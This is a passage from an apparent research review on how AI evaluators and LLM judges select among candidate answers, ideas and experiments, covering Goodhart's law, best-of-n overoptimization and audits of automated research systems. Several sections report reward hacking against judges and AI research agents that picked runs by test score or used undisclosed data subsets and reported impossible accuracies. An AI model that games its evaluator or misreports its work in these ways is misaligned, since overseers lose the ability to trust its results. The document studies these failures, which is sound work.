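When *c* = 0, this reduces to the earlier 1/(1 + σ²). Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that quality varies more than error, which makes the share always positive. If error varies more than quality, the share can be negative. For example, if σ = 2 and *c* = −1.5, the best-scoring of a hundred candidates is on average 0.89 standard deviations worse than one picked at random. An LLM judge might come close to this if it rewarded confident claims and the weakest methods had the most confident write-ups.

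### Goodhart's law

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The law comes from a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made about British monetary policy in 1975. Keith Hoskin gave it its modern form in 1996, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in 1997.

The law covers several different mechanisms. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that has four:

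- **Regressional.** The score is quality plus noise, so selecting on it also selects noise. This is the *S* = *T* + *E* model.
- **Extremal.** The score tracks quality among ordinary candidates but stops doing so among extreme ones. Longer answers may be better up to a point, and an evaluator that learned "longer is better" will then prefer answers far past that point.
- **Causal.** A feature goes along with quality without producing it. Careful researchers tend to run many ablations, but an agent that adds ablations to a careless study does not make it careful.
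- **Adversarial.** Whoever produces the candidates manipulates the score deliberately.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify the law by how much damage results. They call it weak when further optimization is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful, and they show that which form occurs depends on the tails of the error. Majka and El-Mhamdi add a benign form, in which the selected candidates keep getting better but the score becomes less useful for telling them apart. The simple model behaves this way. With σ = 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.71 over all candidates but only about 0.30 within the top 1%. A lab that has narrowed the field to a few finalists therefore has little reason to trust the same score to rank them.

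### Overoptimization curves

Best-of-*n* sampling is the simplest experimental version of the lab's problem. A language model writes *n* answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

Gao and colleagues measured what happens to true quality as *n* grows. Human ratings would have cost too much, so they let a large reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the truth and trained smaller ones, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it. They then selected answers with the small models and scored the winners with the large one. The true score first rose and then fell, following

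*R* = *d*(α − β*d*), with *d* = √(log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*).

The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model would normally write. It grows slowly with *n*, from about 3.6 at *n* = 100 to about 10 at *n* = 60,000. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that value. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the best *n* would be about 148. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000.

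For large *n*, *d* grows in proportion to the expected maximum *m*, so α*d* behaves like the gain in the simple model. The loss, β*d*², has no counterpart in the simple model. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to the extremal mechanism, because strong selection favors answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Kwa and colleagues similarly attribute the fall to a dependence between error and quality, since the reward models they tested had light tails. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, larger reward models had a smaller β.

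The "truth" in this design was itself a model, but Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, found the same rise and fall on questions with known answers. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from a small Llama model and used a reward model to choose among them. Accuracy on GSM8K, which contains school-level maths problems, peaked at 79.3% and had dropped to 71.5% by *n* = 512. On BigBench-Hard, which contains varied reasoning tasks, it dropped from 17.3% to 1.7%. When they subtracted a penalty for answers that were unusual for the reward model, accuracy at *n* = 512 was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. This supports the extremal explanation, because penalising unusual answers should do little against ordinary noise.

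Even when an evaluator misjudges only a small share of answers, picking the top scorer can often select one of its mistakes. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, built an artificial evaluator that was exactly right except among its own highest-scoring answers, where a higher score meant a worse answer. If that region is the top 5%, the best of 10 answers falls into it 40% of the time, and the best of 50 does so 92% of the time. A rule that favours high-scoring answers but does not always take the top one gave about 10% more true reward once *n*, the number of answers, reached roughly 50. Khalaf and colleagues also point out that, as *n* grows, true reward can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise, depending on how it relates to the score. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) constructs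 cases where the shortfall in true reward provably grows at least as fast as √*n* times the reward model's error.

How much selection an evaluator can support depends on what it has learned. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), the possible gain grows roughly as

√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the evaluator and *K* is the divergence that selection produces. Once *K* exceeds about log *M*, choosing from more candidates brings no further gain. Aouad and colleagues trained evaluators on 600 to 300,000 comparisons made by a 70-billion-parameter reward model and let them choose among up to 8,192 answers. The best gain each evaluator could reach followed √log *M* closely. That is slow growth, since 500 times as many comparisons increase √log *M* by only 40%.

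### Judges that look better than they select

In the simple model, the winner's true quality is *m*/√(1 + σ²), compared with *m* for a perfect evaluator. The factor 1/√(1 + σ²) is the correlation between score and quality, so a judge with a published correlation of 0.5 should capture half of the possible gain, whatever the number of candidates.

But a lab that wants to know whether a judge can choose among its hundred methods should measure the correlation within sets of methods for the same problem. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Over all answers, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference ratings, but picking the top-scoring answer to each prompt captured only 21% of the possible gain. Much of the 0.47 came from prompts on which all the answers were good or all were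 bad, which doesn't help in choosing among them. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was 0.27, much closer to the 21%. Selection also suffered because the judge gave both answers the same score in two thirds of the pairs. When it compared two answers directly, the captured gain rose from 21% to 61%, although this was on choices between two answers and included some very easy pairs.

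Research agents are harder to judge than single answers. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether LLM judges would score a verified record of a research agent's work above altered versions containing failures. Judges did this less reliably against four to seven altered versions at once than against one. Some drop is inevitable, because each added version is another chance for the judge to overrate a flawed record. The drop was largest for failures in the agent's process, where the judge had to follow several long records of reasoning and tool use.

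### The effect inside a research loop

Agents that improve a method step by step make this kind of selection many times. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) let language models rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four new versions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a small set of test items. They also measured accuracy on 600 items that the loop never used for selection.

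After the first round, only 4% to 39% of the rewrites were real improvements, which makes the winner's curse worse than the single-choice model suggests. A change that lowers accuracy by one standard deviation of the measurement error will still look like an improvement 16% of the time. When it does, the loop records an average gain of about half a standard deviation, even though accuracy fell by a full standard deviation.

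With 16 items for selection, the final version's score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than its accuracy on the separate items. With 256 items, the excess was 1 to 5 points. Selection also overstated results within single rounds. Hu and Tang took proposals from loops that had used 256 items and picked each round's winner again on only 16. The winner's real advantage over the other proposals was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage. With 16 validation items, two established tools for optimizing prompts also overstated their gains, GEPA by 26 points and MIPROv2 by 7.

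Hu and Tang add to the *S* = *T* + *E* model an error shared by all the proposals in a round, because rewrites of the same text tend to succeed and fail on the same items. A shared error cannot change which proposal wins, but it can make the whole group look better than the version they would replace. The model predicted fairly well how much of the winner's measured advantage was real. It overestimated that share when a few rewrites were disastrous, because a normal distribution underestimates how often disasters occur. It also fitted less well after the loop had reused the same items for several rounds, because part of the current version's score was by then due to luck and new proposals had to beat that inflated score.

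More accurate scores did not always lead to better results. On one classification task, loops that used more items for selection ended with higher true accuracy, but on GSM8K they did not. If the proposals contain few real improvements, a better evaluator mostly makes the loop's reported gains more accurate.

On longer research tasks, the harm from selecting the evaluator's errors is harder to isolate. *AIRA_2* cites experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of machine-learning competitions, in which agents won medals 9 to 13 percentage points more often when researchers chose the final submission by its test score rather than its validation score. The medals depended on the same test score, so part of the difference is luck on the test set, and the figure overstates how much a better evaluator could have helped. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why the gap between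 validation and test performance stays small in ordinary machine-learning research, even though an agent that repeatedly queries a validation set could in principle tune its model to those examples.

Measuring the chosen result again on fresh data removes the part of the overestimate that comes from chance, because the new measurement's random error played no role in the choice. In *Selecting LLM-Generated Hypotheses Raises Truth Beyond What an LLM Panel Expects*, Yang and Shi (2026) picked one promising setup after looking at 19 evaluations, so they ran it again before relying on its score. A second measurement with the same blind spot would repeat the systematic part of the error.

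## When the truth can be checked afterwards, how good were the evaluator's choices?

Measuring how well an evaluator chooses requires cases where it picks without knowing the answer and experimenters can check the answer later. Such cases are rare in research because someone has to test the rejected candidates as well as the chosen ones. Yang and Shi used two benchmarks for which other researchers had already run every possible experiment.

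### Hypotheses with an answer table

NAS-Bench-201 lists the accuracy of 15,625 small image-recognition networks on three datasets. These are all the possible designs with six connections that each carry one of five operations (5⁶ = 15,625). HPOBench does the same for 30,000 combinations of settings for a simpler neural network.

A language model proposes claims about how two parts of a design interact, for example that putting a 3×3 convolution (a standard image-processing operation) on connection 2 helps less when connection 0 is missing. To check this claim, Yang and Shi look up the edit's effect on each of the 12,500 designs it would change, then compare the average effect in the 2,500 designs without connection 0 with the average in the rest. The claim counts as true if the difference has the stated direction and is at least 2 percentage points on all three datasets. The differences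 are 1.93, 2.73 and 2.57 points, so the claim is narrowly false.

Of the 1,740 possible claims of this kind about NAS-Bench-201, 198 are true. For HPOBench, with a threshold of half a point, 41 of 296 are true. Random guesses would therefore have a precision, the share of proposed claims that are true, of 11% on NAS-Bench-201 and 14% on HPOBench. Language models do much better. When simply asked for ten claims about NAS-Bench-201, Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached a precision of 79%, Claude Opus 5.5 87% and GPT-6 Astra 69%.

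### Tuning a strategy for a judge's ratings

A system that generates hypotheses needs a strategy, which consists of instructions for the model, the number of claims to draft and a rule for choosing which to keep. Yang and Shi had Opus rewrite the strategy over three rounds to raise a score. In one search, Opus also acted as the judge that set the score. It rated each set of claims from 1 to 10 for novelty and again for quality, without seeing whether the claims were true.

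The search used Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201. Yang and Shi then tested the resulting strategy in 24 new runs for each of three generators on both benchmarks.

| Benchmark and generator | Judge's total rating, plain request → tuned | Precision, plain request → tuned | Fall in precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAS-Bench-201, Sonnet | rated later, rose by 0.67 | 79% → 43% | 46% |
| NAS-Bench-201, Opus | 8.25 → 8.88 | 87% → 28% | 68% |
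| NAS-Bench-201, GPT-6 Astra | 8.04 → 8.63 | 69% → 26% | 62% |
| HPOBench, Sonnet | 8.12 → 9.17 | 82% → 43% | 48% |
| HPOBench, Opus | 8.17 → 9.96 | 90% → 42% | 53% |
| HPOBench, GPT-6 Astra | 8.33 → 8.63 | 89% → 35% | 61% |

The text of the tuned strategy explains much of the fall. It banned two kinds of claim "because experts find them obvious". One kind is about the operation that the edit replaces, for example that an upgrade helps more when it replaces a weak operation than a strong one. The other kind is that an edit matters less when the rest of the design leaves the edited part unused. On NAS-Bench-201, claims of the first kind are true 27.5% of the time. Claims about a missing connection, which include most of the second kind, are true 17.3% of the time, and all other claims only 6.7%. These other claims made up 3% of Sonnet's proposals before tuning and 74% afterwards. Experts find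 the banned claims obvious because there is good reason to expect them to be true, so a strategy that avoids obvious claims also avoids many true ones.

The tuned strategy's claims were also less often true than other claims of the same type. On HPOBench, all of its claims belonged to the third group, and between 35% and 43% of them were true. When the models were simply asked for claims, 80% to 96% of those in the third group were true.

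Before the tuning, the judge's ratings were somewhat informative. Over 72 earlier runs, its quality rating tended to rise with the number of true claims (correlation 0.53), and its novelty rating tended to fall when other models rated the claims as more likely (−0.58). The tuned strategy seems to have raised the total score mainly by raising the novelty rating. When GPT-6 Astra judged the same sets, it rated the tuned ones higher for novelty but lower for quality in all six comparisons.

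All this evidence concerns one strategy from one search, so it shows that tuning for a judge can sharply reduce precision, but not how often this happens. The strategy did no better on a private table of results from another field. In eight runs there, the judge's rating rose from 6.63 to 8.75 while precision fell from 40% to 3%, about the same as random guessing.

### Drafting 30 claims and keeping 10

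In another search, Yang and Shi scored strategies by how many of their claims were true and unexpected by other models. This search produced a strategy in which the generator drafts 30 claims and then, in a separate step, keeps 10. The generator is instructed to keep claims to which it assigns a probability of at least 55% but predicts other models will assign less than 50%.

Precision alone would be a poor measure of this strategy, because a generator could raise it by proposing only what everyone already believes. Yang and Shi therefore use excess truth, which measures how many more claims are true than other language models would expect. For the claims *h* in one run,

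*R* = Σ (*T*ₕ − πₕ),

where *T*ₕ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The term πₕ is the probability that a panel of other models gives the claim, adjusted to match how often such claims really are true across the whole benchmark. A true claim that the panel gave 0.9 adds 0.1 to the total, and a true claim that it gave 0.2 adds 0.8. A false claim that it gave 0.9 subtracts 0.9.

For Sonnet on NAS-Bench-201, the strategy raised excess truth by 1.77 claims per run compared with simply asking for ten, and precision went from 79% to 83%. To find out whether the selection step or the larger draft was responsible, Yang and Shi compared several ways of keeping ten claims out of thirty:

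| How the ten claims were chosen | Excess truth per run | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for ten, no selection | 1.10 | 79% |
| Random ten of the thirty | 1.32 | 75% |
| Those the generator picks as most likely true | 0.91 | 82% |
| Those it believes but expects others to doubt | 2.87 | 83% |
| Those the panel rated least likely | 3.42 | 66% |

The larger draft helped little, since ten random claims from it did only slightly better than a plain request. Asking the generator for the most likely claims gave higher precision than choosing ten at random, but the panel also expected most of those claims. The last method has the highest excess truth because it uses the same panel probabilities that the formula subtracts, and a real system would not have those probabilities.

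It is unclear how Sonnet selected claims successfully. When asked separately for probabilities, it rated only 27% of the claims it had kept at 55% or higher, compared with 45% of those it had dropped. Sonnet may therefore not follow the written rule when it selects.

Yang and Shi confirmed the gain for only one generator on one benchmark. The same rule, applied to claims from GPT-6 Astra, beat choosing the likeliest claims on NAS-Bench-201 but not on HPOBench. The gain also depends on a few claims that came up repeatedly, since the 240 claims kept over 24 runs include only 93 different ones. Resampling only the runs gives a 90% interval of 1.30 to 2.25 for the gain, and resampling the claims too widens it to 0.38 to 3.30. When Sonnet's own probabilities replace the panel's, the interval from resampling both includes zero.

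About 0.73 of the 1.77 came from losing less on false claims, mostly near misses. The largest single contribution came from the convolution claim described earlier. The panel gave it a probability of 0.97, Sonnet often proposed it when simply asked, and the selecting strategy avoided it. That claim would have been true with a threshold of 1.5 points instead of 2, but the strategy still had an advantage at every threshold from 1 to 3 points.

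Excess truth can also rise under a bad strategy. On NAS-Bench-201, the strategy tuned for the judge raised excess truth by 0.88 for Sonnet and 1.04 for GPT-6 Astra, even though precision collapsed. The panel had also doubted many of the false claims, so those claims lowered excess truth only slightly. Yang and Shi therefore count a gain in excess truth as an improvement only if precision stays at 80% or more of its level in the comparison runs.

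An earlier measure of surprise had a worse fault because it ignored the possibility of no real difference, which the panel usually considered most likely. The panel estimated only how likely an edit was to have a higher effect under some condition, and the measure treated the remaining probability as the chance of a lower effect. As a result, none of the true claims about lower effects could count as surprising. Three stages of tests with criteria fixed in advance confirmed a gain, but it largely disappeared once Yang and Shi corrected the measure.

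### Ratings before and after the work is done

Most research has no answer key, so checking an idea means carrying it out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about prompting language models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas and human experts the other 19. Each researcher spent about 100 hours on one idea and wrote a short paper, which four or five experts reviewed without knowing where the idea came from. In an earlier study, other experts had rated the same ideas before anyone tried them.

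| Average rating, 1 to 10 | AI ideas, before → after | Human ideas, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | 4.91 → 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | 4.40 → 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | 4.83 → 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | 4.60 → 3.97 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores on all four ratings. Si and colleagues assigned ideas at random within each researcher's preferred topics, so the fall does not come from picking the best-rated ideas. The human ideas ended ahead on every rating, but with only 43 ideas that lead could be due to chance.

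Early ratings can help a lab choose among AI ideas only if they predict the later ratings. In most cases the two were only weakly correlated. For the excitement of AI ideas the correlation was moderately negative, so picking the ideas that reviewers initially found most exciting would not have helped.

The written reviews suggest that this happened because, before the experiments, reviewers often judged an idea on the assumption that it would work. Afterwards they could see that a method barely improved on a simple prompt, needed a lot of computing or had never been compared with strong alternatives. Some AI ideas had also included evaluations that were too expensive to run. One plan to have native speakers of many languages rate the results had impressed the early reviewers, but the researcher who carried out the idea used a language model instead. Researchers dropped human evaluations from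 six AI ideas and from none of the ideas written by people, though excluding those six did not change the main result.

The later ratings are still opinions, though better informed, and the AI ideas came from a 2024 model. The study is best read as a test of what reviewers can judge from a proposal alone. Reviewers overrated the AI proposals much more than the human ones, so a committee that ranked both together from the proposals alone would have favoured the wrong group or, at best, gained nothing.

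### Comparing novelty ratings with later papers

*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) tested research ideas against later publications instead of new experiments. A language model wrote 200 ideas, supposedly from the standpoint of June 2023. Half came from a system that first looked up related papers, and half from a plain prompt. Jiang compared each idea with 27,589 papers from the following 30 months. If any were similar enough, the idea received the score of the best match, based on citations and whether the paper appeared at a leading conference. Otherwise it scored zero.

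The ideas written with the help of related papers averaged 0.297 on this measure, and the others 0.119. An LLM judge rated the two groups almost the same overall, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10, and rated the second group as more novel. Within the first group, ideas that the judge rated as more novel tended to score lower in hindsight (a correlation of −0.29). In the second group the correlation was −0.14, which could be due to chance.

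The LLM judge gave 8.0 to a game-theoretic framework for aligning systems of several agents, an idea that matched no later paper. It gave a lower score, 7.33, to a more specific proposal for making image generators efficient, which matched a paper that later received 53 citations. Jiang concludes that LLM judges overvalue ideas that merely sound novel.

The measure may account for part of this result. An idea scores well only if it resembles something that other people published, so a very unusual idea tends to score zero even if it is good. Jiang acknowledges this bias towards conformity. Ideas based on existing papers may also match later papers more easily because they share vocabulary. The model that wrote the ideas was trained on data up to December 2023, so it may have seen some of the "future" papers. The experiment is good evidence that judged novelty does not predict what a field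 will do next, but much weaker evidence that novel ideas are worse.

### Predicting which of two ideas will work

An evaluator may do better if it has to predict a measurement. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of methods that published papers had compared on the same benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs to predict, from descriptions with the results removed, which method won on more of the benchmarks, and let it look up earlier papers. On 1,585 test pairs that each included at least one newer method, it was right 77% of the time.

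Without the training, GPT-4.1 scored about 51%, which is better than guessing, although Wen and colleagues describe it as no better. They asked about each pair twice, in both orders, and counted an answer as wrong if the model's choice changed. Random answers would therefore score only about 25%, as Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) point out in *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*. For example, a model that gave inconsistent answers on 30% of pairs and scored 51% would be right on 73% of the pairs where it was consistent.

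On 45 harder pairs, the trained system got 29 right (64.4%) and the majority vote of five experts got 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the size of the lead is uncertain. Wen and colleagues also tested the system on 33 comparisons based on unpublished ideas, about half of them AI-written, that researchers had carried out. It got 21 right. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time.

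Mule and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters, to do the task using pairs from public leaderboards. It scored 77.1%, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without this training. On leaderboards from fields outside language processing, both scored 46%. The best version of the trained model scored 67.5% on the test set from Wen and colleagues, below the 77% scored by the system trained for that set. What these models learn from past results therefore carries over only partly to new kinds of comparison.

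Newer models can make useful predictions without special training. In Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, five models predicted how 269 proposed changes to working code would alter its score in eight machine-learning competitions. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and its predictions had a squared correlation of 0.49 with the results. In the simple model of the previous section, the correlation is the share of the best idea's gain over an average idea that an evaluator's top pick should achieve. That share is about √0.49, or 70%, for Claude Opus 5.5 and 36% for the weakest model, Kimi K3.

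A lab should probably expect less than 70%. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the changes to make the score worse, to get outcomes in both directions. Telling helpful changes from harmful ones is likely easier than ranking changes all meant to help. Performance also varied by task. For GPT-6 Astra, the squared correlation was 0.81 on one competition and 0.02 on another, where its top pick would have captured only about 14% of the possible gain.

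Agents have more trouble choosing among their own proposals for open-ended work. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) gave agents recent papers and asked them to propose and rank five small follow-up experiments each. Other agents then attempted all 415 proposals, and three language models judged the value of the results. An agent's top-ranked experiment was judged the most valuable in its set more often than a random pick would have been. But Kanke found no evidence that it did better than the experiment the agent had written down first. Agents may already write down their best idea first, in which case ranking adds little. The result could also be affected by blind spots that the models share.

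### When a selector grades its own choices

All the tests so far used some evidence that the evaluator did not have when it chose. In *MIRAI*, Li and Jacobson (2026) examine a case without such evidence. Their model, also called MIRAI, predicts a paper's citations from its title, abstract and date. On real papers from 2021, its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.62 with citations five years later.

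Li and Jacobson then used MIRAI to choose among research proposals. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 32 proposals, each combining an older paper with a recent one, and MIRAI picked the one with the highest predicted impact. In a second version of the system, Haiku made the choice. A third version produced only one proposal.

When MIRAI graded the results, it rated its own picks above Haiku's in 96% of 300 trials and above the unselected proposals in all of them. Li and Jacobson call this result "largely tautological", because MIRAI had chosen its picks for their high MIRAI scores. When GPT-5.4 graded them instead, Haiku's picks won 62% of the comparisons with MIRAI's and lost 22%, with the rest tied.

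The second result doesn't show that Haiku chose better. GPT-5.4 and Haiku come from different companies, but language models may favor similar proposals, and nobody has carried out or cited these ones. It is more informative that MIRAI, which had no part in the original selection, chose Haiku's picks over unselected proposals 79% of the time. This suggests that the two selectors favor some of the same features, but it is still unknown whether those features lead to good research.

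MIRAI's accuracy on published papers does not show how good its choices were either, because picking the highest-scoring proposal can favour abstracts unlike the real papers MIRAI was trained on. Li and Jacobson kept the number of proposals at 32 partly to limit this risk.

### What made selection help or hurt

Yang and Shi's helpful and harmful strategies differed mainly in the feedback used to find them. The search that produced the harmful strategy used the judge's ratings, while the search that produced the helpful one used the answer table, which the strategy no longer needed once the search was over. The amount of selection does not explain why one helped and the other hurt. Both strategies drafted more claims than they needed, and the harmful one selected less strictly, keeping 10 out of 20 rather than 10 out of 30.

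Training on outcomes similarly improved prediction. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from about 51% to 77% when Wen and colleagues trained it on which ideas had won, but was only 48% when they trained it on its own explanations for the correct answers.

Feedback from real outcomes does not guarantee a good rule, however. A third search by Yang and Shi rewarded the number of true claims, and it produced a cautious strategy whose claims other models already expected. The search that found the helpful strategy was a second attempt, and it scored strategies with the faulty measure of surprise. The first attempt had found nothing better than a plain request.

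What the evaluator is asked also matters. Claude Opus 5.5 had no special training for the competitions, yet it predicted scores fairly well when it could see the code and the proposed change. When the same model judged novelty and quality, it guided the search that ruined precision. Asking what score a change will produce gives the evaluator a definite quantity to estimate, and a lab can check those estimates by running a few of the experiments the evaluator advised against.

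## What can an evaluator not see in a finished paper?

A reviewer of a finished paper usually has only the authors' account of what happened. Suppose two agents submit identical papers on making a model admit uncertainty, each reporting 84% accuracy on a held-out test. One agent ran the method once, while the other tried a hundred settings and reported the best test score without mentioning the rest. An evaluator that reads only the papers has no basis for treating them differently. Even if it knows from experience that 30% of such papers hide a search of this kind, it should put the chance at 30% for both.

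A short formula shows what skill can and cannot do here. Take a set of papers, half of them with a hidden flaw, and an evaluator that flags a share *t* of the flawed papers and a share *f* of the sound ones. Its accuracy is

½(1 + *t* − *f*).

If flawed and sound papers look alike, an evaluator will flag the same share of flawed papers (*t*) as of sound ones (*f*), whatever rule they use. With equal numbers of each, accuracy stays at 50%. A more suspicious evaluator flags more of both. To flag flawed papers at a higher rate than sound ones, an evaluator needs evidence that differs between the two groups.

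In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who all work for the company Hosho, tested how much this matters for LLM judges. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system answered that the passages it had retrieved did not give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge could also read the passages, it flagged the answer, because one passage gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

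A better judge did not make up for the missing passages. On a benchmark of claims checked against source texts, three judges whose prices differed at least tenfold had balanced accuracies (the average of their accuracy on faulty and on sound items) between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. General knowledge can partly compensate for a missing source, since a judge may recognise a false claim without looking it up, but it is little help in checking what a particular agent did on a particular occasion.

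### Choosing a run by its test score

The reward functions of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2 use test results to choose among runs, and an evaluator cannot detect this from the finished paper. To measure the influence of test results, Luo and colleagues took their sets of five candidates and reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best validation score had the worst test score, and vice versa. A reward function that did not use test scores would have made the same choices as before.

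| Candidate's rank on training and validation | Agent Laboratory, normal → reversed | The AI Scientist v2, normal → reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% → 43.5% | 82.0% → 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% → 20.5% | 8.0% → 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% → 11.0% | 7.5% → 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% → 15.0% | 2.5% → 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% → 10.0% | 0.0% → 49.0% |

After the reversal, The AI Scientist v2 chose the candidate with the worst validation score in 49% of 200 trials, up from 0%. Agent Laboratory did so in 10% of trials, up from 1%.

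When researchers test several candidates and report the one with the best test score, that score overstates, on average, how well the method will do on new data. Suppose every candidate has a true accuracy of 80% and the test has 500 examples. Chance moves each score by about 1.8 points, so the best of five will score about 2.1 points too high on average, and the best of a hundred about 4.5 points too high. In either case the paper reports only the winner's score, and readers cannot tell how many other candidates there were. Luo and colleagues compare the practice to p-hacking, in which a researcher runs many analyses and reports the ones that came out well.

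Choosing by test score may be reasonable when validation and test results conflict, because the test result is also evidence and the candidate that does well on it could be the better method. It becomes a problem when the system then reports the same score as an independent measurement. The reversal created a much sharper conflict than most real projects would contain, so the table shows how heavily the two reward functions weigh test scores, but not how much those functions have inflated actual results.

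### Changes the paper does not mention

Luo and colleagues found other departures from the plan by setting a task for which they knew the highest accuracy a method should reach. The systems had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes. The researchers secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so even a method that had learned the rule perfectly should have matched only about 80% or 70% of them.

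In four of 20 runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported test accuracies between 97% and 100%. It had tested its method on a sample of the data or on data it had generated itself, and its papers did not always mention this. Luo and colleagues found no sign that it had trained on the test data. Agent Laboratory used a subset of the data in one of its 20 runs and synthetic data in another, according to its logs to make training faster, and neither paper disclosed this. An outside reviewer who did not know about the flipped labels, which made 100% accuracy impossible, would have seen an excellent result.

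The systems could also choose between two equally valid measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to sequences with many different shapes, and the other to sequences with many colours. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20. It seems to have followed the order of the list rather than picked the more flattering number, and Luo and colleagues found no clear evidence of deliberate gaming. But an evaluator can't tell from the finished paper whether a measure was chosen by accident or to impress, because the paper reads the same either way.

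Plain mistakes can be equally hard to spot. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) recounts an independent test of The AI Scientist by Joeran Beel and colleagues. Coding errors stopped five of the system's twelve proposed experiments, and four of the seven resulting papers contained wrong or invented numbers. A reviewer can catch an invented number if it contradicts another number in the paper. Otherwise, the reviewer needs the experiment's output.

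### The same audit with and without logs

Luo and colleagues tested how well an LLM auditor could detect these flaws. They gave it research projects with and without five kinds of flaw: a poor choice of benchmark, data leakage, misuse of metrics, selection by test score, and undisclosed changes to the dataset. The auditor had written rules on what to look for. It read only the paper in one condition, and in the other it also had the generated code and the trace logs, which record everything the agent tried.

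In the latest version of the study, published in October 2026, the auditor was right 53.7% of the time with the paper alone and 81.5% of the time with the logs and code. In an earlier version, which covered four of the five flaws, the figures were 51.4% and 74.0%.

The earlier version also gives false alarms. With the paper alone, the auditor flagged 47% of flawed projects and 44.3% of sound ones, so its warnings carried almost no information. With logs and code it flagged 78.3% and 30%. Those rates come from sets in which half the projects were flawed. A lab with 1,000 projects, 100 of them flawed, could expect roughly this:

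| Auditor's evidence | Flawed projects flagged | Sound projects flagged | Flawed share of the unflagged projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 47 of 100 | 399 of 900 | 9.6% |
| Paper, logs and code | 78 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 3.3% |

If the lab discarded every project flagged by the audit with logs, it would cut the share of flawed work by two thirds but lose 270 sound projects. Fewer than one in four flagged projects would actually be flawed, so the flags are good enough to decide which projects a person should look at first, but too unreliable for automatic rejection. If the lab used the audit of papers alone, it would discard even more sound projects and barely change the share of flawed ones.

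The test probably exaggerates how much the logs help with some flaws. Data leakage and metric misuse were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by altering code, intermediate results or logs. If the paper stayed the same, reading it could not have revealed the flaw. The comparison is more natural for poor benchmark choice and selection by test score, which the systems did unprompted. In the earlier version, the logs raised accuracy from 57.5% to 72.5% for benchmark choice and from 53.5% to 70.0% for selection by test score.

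### Planted errors and deleted information

A reviewer can also miss a flaw that is visible in the paper. Planted errors help distinguish these misses from flaws that the paper doesn't reveal. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30. Together the systems caught 93.

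The best system missed 29 errors, but other systems caught 22 of them, so the evidence for those 22 must have been in the papers. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An omission leaves no contradiction on the page, so a reviewer has to know what ought to be there. A reviewer with a checklist may still notice, for example, that a paper never gives its sample size. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so some systems may have caught more errors just by reporting more problems overall.

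*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open language models, describes a larger test in which eleven models reviewed 200 papers with 717 known issues. GPT-6 Astra found every issue in 92 of the papers, and no other model did so in more than 49. All eleven missed the same 72 issues. The models were weakest on overclaims, where the prose claims more than the mathematics supports. On average, they found 35% of these, compared with 50% of the issues in formal results. A reader can detect an overclaim by comparing two parts of the same paper, so access to logs would not help much here, and the reviewer's skill matters more.

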